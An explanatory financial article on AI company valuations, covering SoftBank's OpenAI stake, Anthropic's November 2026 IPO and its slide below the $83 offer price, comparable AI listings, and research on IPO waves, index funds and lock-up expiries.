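SoftBank Group reports a net asset value, its own unaudited estimate of what its holdings are worth minus its net debt. This was a record ¥40.1 trillion at the end of March, and the OpenAI stake was equal to roughly 30% of that. SoftBank's other holdings include the chip designer Arm, a Japanese telecom company and shares in T-Mobile, so its share price can move a long way for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, and its debt magnifies those moves.

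SoftBank's shares also usually trade below its net asset value. The discount was about 40% in August 2025, but the discount alone does not show how stock investors value OpenAI. Suppose an investment company has $50 of OpenAI shares, $100 of other assets and $30 of debt, so its net asset value is $120. At a 40% discount its own shares are worth $72, and adding back the debt implies that investors value its assets at $102. If they accept the full $100 for the other assets, they value the OpenAI stake at only $2. If they apply the same discount to all the assets, they value the stake at $34. They may also accept the full value of both but dislike the company's debt, taxes or management.

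SoftBank's share price and OpenAI's valuation have moved in opposite directions. *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) reports that SoftBank's shares had lost about a third of their value in the year to November 10, 2026. OpenAI's headline valuation had more than doubled over about the same period. SoftBank's investors may have doubted that valuation, or they may have worried about how the company would pay for its commitments, including more than $60 billion to OpenAI, according to Parameter. On November 10, before SoftBank announced a quarterly loss of ¥1.1 trillion, its shares jumped nearly 14%. The jump followed a rally in US technology shares, while OpenAI's valuation hadn't changed that day.

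SoftBank also helps set the price of its own holding. It co-led OpenAI's March round and invested again in November. If it applied the November valuation to the shares it held in March, it would record a paper gain of about $37 billion in a quarter when listed AI shares had fallen sharply.

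## What happens when private AI companies list their shares

An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, tests its private valuation because many more people can act on their opinion of the price. A funding round needs only a few willing buyers, but after a listing thousands of investors can buy the shares, some owners can sell them, and the company has to publish audited accounts. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. They rose 17% on the first day and were below their offer price on the fourth.

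### Why the first price is a poor test

A company usually sells only a small part of its shares in an IPO. Founders, employees and earlier investors agree not to sell most of their shares during a lock-up period, which often lasts about six months.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and sells 70 of them. A few enthusiasts would pay $110 or more and want 70 shares between them, while everyone else thinks a share is worth $80. The price will be about $110, which values the company at $110,000. If the owners of the other 930 shares could sell, the price would have to fall toward $80 to attract enough buyers. Syz Group's *How big is the coming wave?* warned before SpaceX's IPO that a shortage of shares could produce a high opening valuation that is weak evidence of fair value.

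Pessimists could push the price down by selling short, but they have to borrow shares first, and locked-up owners generally can't lend theirs. The banks that run the IPO also support the price in the first weeks:

1. They sell about 15% more shares than the planned number.
2. If the price falls below the offer price, they buy the extra shares back in the market, which slows the fall.
3. If the price rises, they use an option to get the extra shares at the offer price instead.

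Anthropic's banks used the option, which raised the IPO from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. That left them little reason to buy shares in the market, so this support was probably gone or nearly gone when the price fell below the offer price.

The offer price tends to be low because banks want the buyers they choose to make a profit. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who keeps records of US IPOs, puts the average first-day gain at about 19% since 1980 and about 65% in 1999 and 2000, during the dot-com boom. Anthropic's 17% gain was close to the long-run average and far below the dot-com one.

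### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and on November 10 it proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Although AI shares were falling, demand was strong enough for Anthropic to set a higher final price of $83 (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026) and increase the number of shares to about 980 million (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The banks set aside up to 20% for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, which brought the total to $119.5 billion.

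| Date | Anthropic's share price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, highest | $115 | +39% |
| November 19, close | Just over $97 | +17% |
| November 20, close | $88.30 | +6% |
| November 23, close | About $87.60 | +6% |
| November 24, lowest | $75.61 | −9% |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | −1% |

By the close on November 24, someone who bought at the opening price had lost 27%, while someone who got shares in the IPO at $83 had lost 1%. The size of the "collapse" therefore depends mostly on whether one measures from the IPO price or from the first trades, when shares were scarcest.

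News reports also valued the whole company very differently, depending on which shares they counted. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, wrote that its value had briefly topped $2 trillion on the first day and dipped to $999.5 billion on November 24, although the share price fell by only about a third. The first figure is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later, about 18 billion in all. The second counts only the roughly 13.2 billion shares that already existed. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, evidently used the smaller count too. The 980 million shares in the IPO were about 7% of the existing shares and 5% of the fully diluted total.

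Private valuations normally use the larger count, which puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion at the November 24 close, 53% more than in its last private round. Subtracting all the money from the IPO and the private sale still leaves an increase of about 40%. The fall below $83 showed that, at that day's price, the IPO buyers had slightly overpaid, but not that the private investors had. It is better evidence against the valuations of roughly $2 trillion that some investors had expected before the autumn sell-off.

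Whether either price was reasonable depends on growth. Stan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. Dina (2026) calculates in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that the company was trading at roughly 40 times its sales over the past 12 months.

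### How much of the fall came from the wider market

Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) attributes the fall partly to a general sell-off in technology shares. That explanation fits Friday, November 20, when Anthropic lost 9.1% and the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.3%, but not the next two trading days. On Monday Anthropic's shares fell almost 1% while the Nasdaq 100 gained more than 6% after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang. On Tuesday Anthropic's shares lost another 6.5%.

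By Tuesday's close, Anthropic's shares were 16% below where they had ended their first day of trading, while the Composite was within about 1% of its close on that first day. Most of Anthropic's decline was therefore specific to the company, but an event study couldn't measure that part properly because a newly listed share has no trading history from which to estimate its normal relationship with the market.

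No obvious bad news about Anthropic's business came out in those days. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reports that the cause of Tuesday's fall was unclear, and quotes the analyst Dan Ives saying that investors were adding risk elsewhere. Some may have sold Anthropic to buy back into Nvidia. The simplest explanation is that the most eager buyers set the first-day price, which then drifted down as they ran out. Peter Andersen, a fund manager quoted by Dina, said the offering "probably came in overpriced", as he thinks most IPOs do.

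Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had apparently agreed to sell shares at the offer price. The filing about his sales looked like bad news, but it isn't evidence that he rushed to sell after the first-day rise. Reuters wrote that he had sold more than 3.37 million shares, worth over $280 million, the day after the debut. Dina reports that he and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, each sold that much in the offering itself. The amounts support Dina's version because they work out to about $83 a share, and the market price was higher on November 20.

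### Other AI listings

The table applies the same measures to other AI companies. The share sold is the money raised divided by the valuation at the offer price, excluding any extra shares the banks sold. A blank means no comparable figure is available.

| Company and first trading day | Last private valuation | Valuation at offer price | Raised | Share sold | First day | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
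| CoreWeave, March 28, 2025 | $23 billion | $23 billion | $1.5 billion | 7% | 0% | Below the offer price on day two; over four times it by June 2025 |
| Zhipu, January 8, 2026 | About $3.5 billion | $6.6 billion | $0.6 billion | 8% | +13% | Several times the offer price by late February |
| MiniMax, January 9, 2026 | About $4 billion | $6.5 billion | $0.6 billion | 10% | +109% | Several times the offer price by late February |
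| SpaceX, June 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $1.77 trillion | $75 billion | 4% | | Below the offer price after about a month |
| Anthropic, November 19, 2026 | $965 billion | $1.5 trillion | $81.3 billion | 5% | +17% | Below the offer price on day four |

CoreWeave had the weakest start. It cut the price and size of its IPO, and Nvidia, its main supplier, bought $250 million of the shares. The shares were flat on their first day but went on to have one of the steepest rises of 2025, so the weak start did not mark the end of enthusiasm for AI. Facebook's shares also fell below their offer price on their second trading day in 2012 and roughly halved within four months, but they later recovered and rose far above the offer price. An early drop below the offer price is a poor guide to whether shares will later rise or fall.

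MiniMax's first-day gain is weak evidence because few of its shares could trade. In Hong Kong, large "cornerstone" investors often commit to buy part of an IPO and hold it for six months. They took more than half of the shares in each of the two Chinese offerings, which left perhaps 4% of each company available to trade.

SpaceX is closest to Anthropic in size, but most of its business isn't AI, and its last private valuation came from its merger with xAI rather than from outside investors. The memory-chip maker SK hynix raised $26.5 billion on Nasdaq in July, but its shares already traded in Seoul, so the sale didn't test a private valuation.

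None of the five offerings valued the company below its last private round. This offers limited reassurance because companies choose when to list, and one that can't get the price it wants usually waits. OpenAI, for example, plans to list in 2027. A record of only completed IPOs leaves out the companies whose private valuations public investors would have rejected.

### Whether a wave of IPOs is a warning

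The ECB warned in November 2026 that many large IPOs could be a sign of exuberance late in a boom, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). The reasoning is that owners know their companies better than outsiders do and prefer to sell shares when prices are high. If many of them sell at once, they may think buyers are overpaying.

US IPOs raised $155.8 billion in 2026 through July 2, compared with $31.6 billion in the same part of 2025, according to *The Mega-IPO Era Is Rewiring Equity Market Structure*. SpaceX accounted for almost half of the 2026 figure, but the other IPOs still raised more than twice the 2025 total.

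The best-known evidence that share sales predict returns is Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler's *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000). The equity share is the value of the new shares US companies sell in a year, as a percentage of all the new shares and bonds they sell. If they sell $200 billion of shares and $800 billion of bonds, it is 20%. Between 1928 and 1997, the stock market tended to do badly in the year after a high equity share.

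Low returns alone wouldn't prove that prices had been too high, because investors may have accepted them in advance. Baker and Wurgler answered that the equity share sometimes predicted negative returns, which investors were unlikely to have accepted knowingly.

*Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?* (Butler, Grullon and Weston, 2005) disputed the finding. If companies sell more shares as prices rise, the heaviest sales will, in hindsight, have come just before the peak, even if no manager foresaw it. An investor can't use that pattern, because nobody knows at the time which year's sales will be the heaviest. *Predicting Returns with Managerial Decision Variables* (Baker, Taliaferro and Wurgler, 2006) replied that this effect was too small to explain most of the original result.

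The equity share is also a weaker warning sign in 2026 than the IPO headlines. AI companies borrowed heavily that year too, so the equity share must have risen less than the value of new shares. AI investors have more reason to worry about the finding by Greenwood and colleagues that heavy share sales were more common in the industry booms that later crashed.

The most obvious other reason for companies to list is that they need the money. Anthropic, for example, has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Michelle Lowry's *Why Does IPO Volume Fluctuate So Much?* (2003) found that companies' need for capital and investors' optimism both explained changes in the number of US IPOs, so both explanations can be right.

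AI developers have also listed at a later stage than many dot-com companies did. The Irish Times' *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out that start-ups can now grow for years on private money, such as the $122 billion OpenAI raised in one round. Schimmel, in *The mega IPOs of 2026*, agrees that peaks in IPOs often coincide with a strong appetite for risk, but considers excessive growth forecasts the main danger, since many AI companies already have substantial revenue. That revenue makes a sudden failure less likely, but the shares could still be overpriced.

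### New shares and index funds

If investors sell other shares to buy Anthropic's, the prices of those other shares may fall. The Financial Times' *Wall Street's IPO boom threatens era of shrinking US stock supply* reports that the supply of US shares had been shrinking for more than two decades, and that investors feared the IPOs of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could strain demand just as companies were buying back fewer of their own shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was preparing to sell some AI shares, told the news site Semafor that demand for them far exceeded supply.

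Some comparisons exaggerate the scale of these listings. Cambridge Associates notes that the three companies' expected value of nearly $4 trillion exceeds everything raised in IPOs during the dot-com era, but this compares the value of whole companies with the money raised by selling parts of companies. Tunguz (2026), in *SpaceX, OpenAI & Anthropic IPOs*, estimated that the three would raise $432 billion to $576 billion if they sold the usual proportion of their shares. SpaceX and Anthropic each sold a much smaller proportion, raising $179 billion between them.

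A rough calculation suggests that the effect on the market was modest. Anthropic's $119.5 billion was about 0.2% of the S&P 500's value. By Gabaix and Koijen's high estimate of $5 in market value for each $1 moved, that much new supply would lower share prices by about 1% if no new money came in, compared with the 8.6% that the S&P 500 lost in the week of the IPO.

Index funds are the other channel. Scommegna's *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (2026), published in the ECB's November review, examines it. These funds hold every company in an index in proportion to its weight, so they must buy a company when it joins, whatever the price. Unless savers are adding money, the funds pay by selling a little of their other holdings. Index providers used to wait longer before admitting new listings, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that SpaceX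 got a fast track into the Nasdaq 100. Two fund managers at Aegon told Investment Officer that faster entry could turn index funds into "mechanical buyers very soon after trading begins".

MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, scheduled Anthropic's entry into its indexes for the close of trading on November 30. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, or about $28 billion at $82 a share. Such purchases support the share price, but index funds make them without judging whether the company is worth that price.

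But other traders know the dates too and can buy in advance. In *The Disappearing Index Effect*, Greenwood and Sammon found that the average price jump for companies joining the S&P 500 shrank from more than 7% in the 1990s to less than 1% in recent years. Most of those companies had been listed for years, however, so the jump could be larger for a new listing with few shares available to trade.

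### When insiders can sell

The next test comes when lock-ups expire and insiders can sell. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson argued in *DotCom Mania* (2003) that expiring lock-ups helped end the internet boom. While insiders couldn't sell and short sellers struggled to borrow shares, optimists set the prices. Unusually many lock-ups then expired in the first half of 2000, insiders sold heavily, and there were more shares than the optimists could buy. In the months after their lock-ups ended, internet shares underperformed comparable investments by as much as 33% on average.

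In ordinary times the effect is much smaller. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001) examined 1,948 US lock-ups from 1988 to 1997 and found an average abnormal loss of 1.5% over three days. Even a loss that small is surprising, because the expiry dates are public and investors should have allowed for them.

*Options and the Bubble* (Battalio and Schultz, 2006) challenged the claim about short selling. An investor who can't borrow a share can still bet against it with options. If pessimists had been shut out of the stock market in 2000, options should have implied lower prices for internet shares than the stock market did. Battalio and Schultz found almost no sign of this. Pessimists about Anthropic could also use options within days. Inquisitr reports that investors traded almost 500,000 options contracts on its shares by noon on November 24. The price may therefore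 have reflected more doubt than the small number of tradable shares suggests.

Recent cases are also mixed. CoreWeave lost about a third of its value in the two days before its main lock-up ended in August 2025, but it had just reported a larger loss than investors expected. Facebook's shares fell 6% when its first lock-up expired in August 2012. Its largest lock-up expiry, that November, made about 800 million more shares available, and the price rose 13%.

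Anthropic's release will be far larger. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual, and Anthropic's November 10 filing lists several dates on which more shares may become eligible for sale. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) predicts that the extra supply will put downward pressure on the share price over the next year. Roughly 12 billion existing shares were not part of the IPO, more than ten times the number that were. But many belong to Amazon, Alphabet and the founders, who may keep most of theirs, and index funds will have to buy more as the number of tradable shares rises. If the price holds up as employees and early investors become able to sell, that will be much better evidence for a $1.5 trillion valuation than the first week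 of trading.
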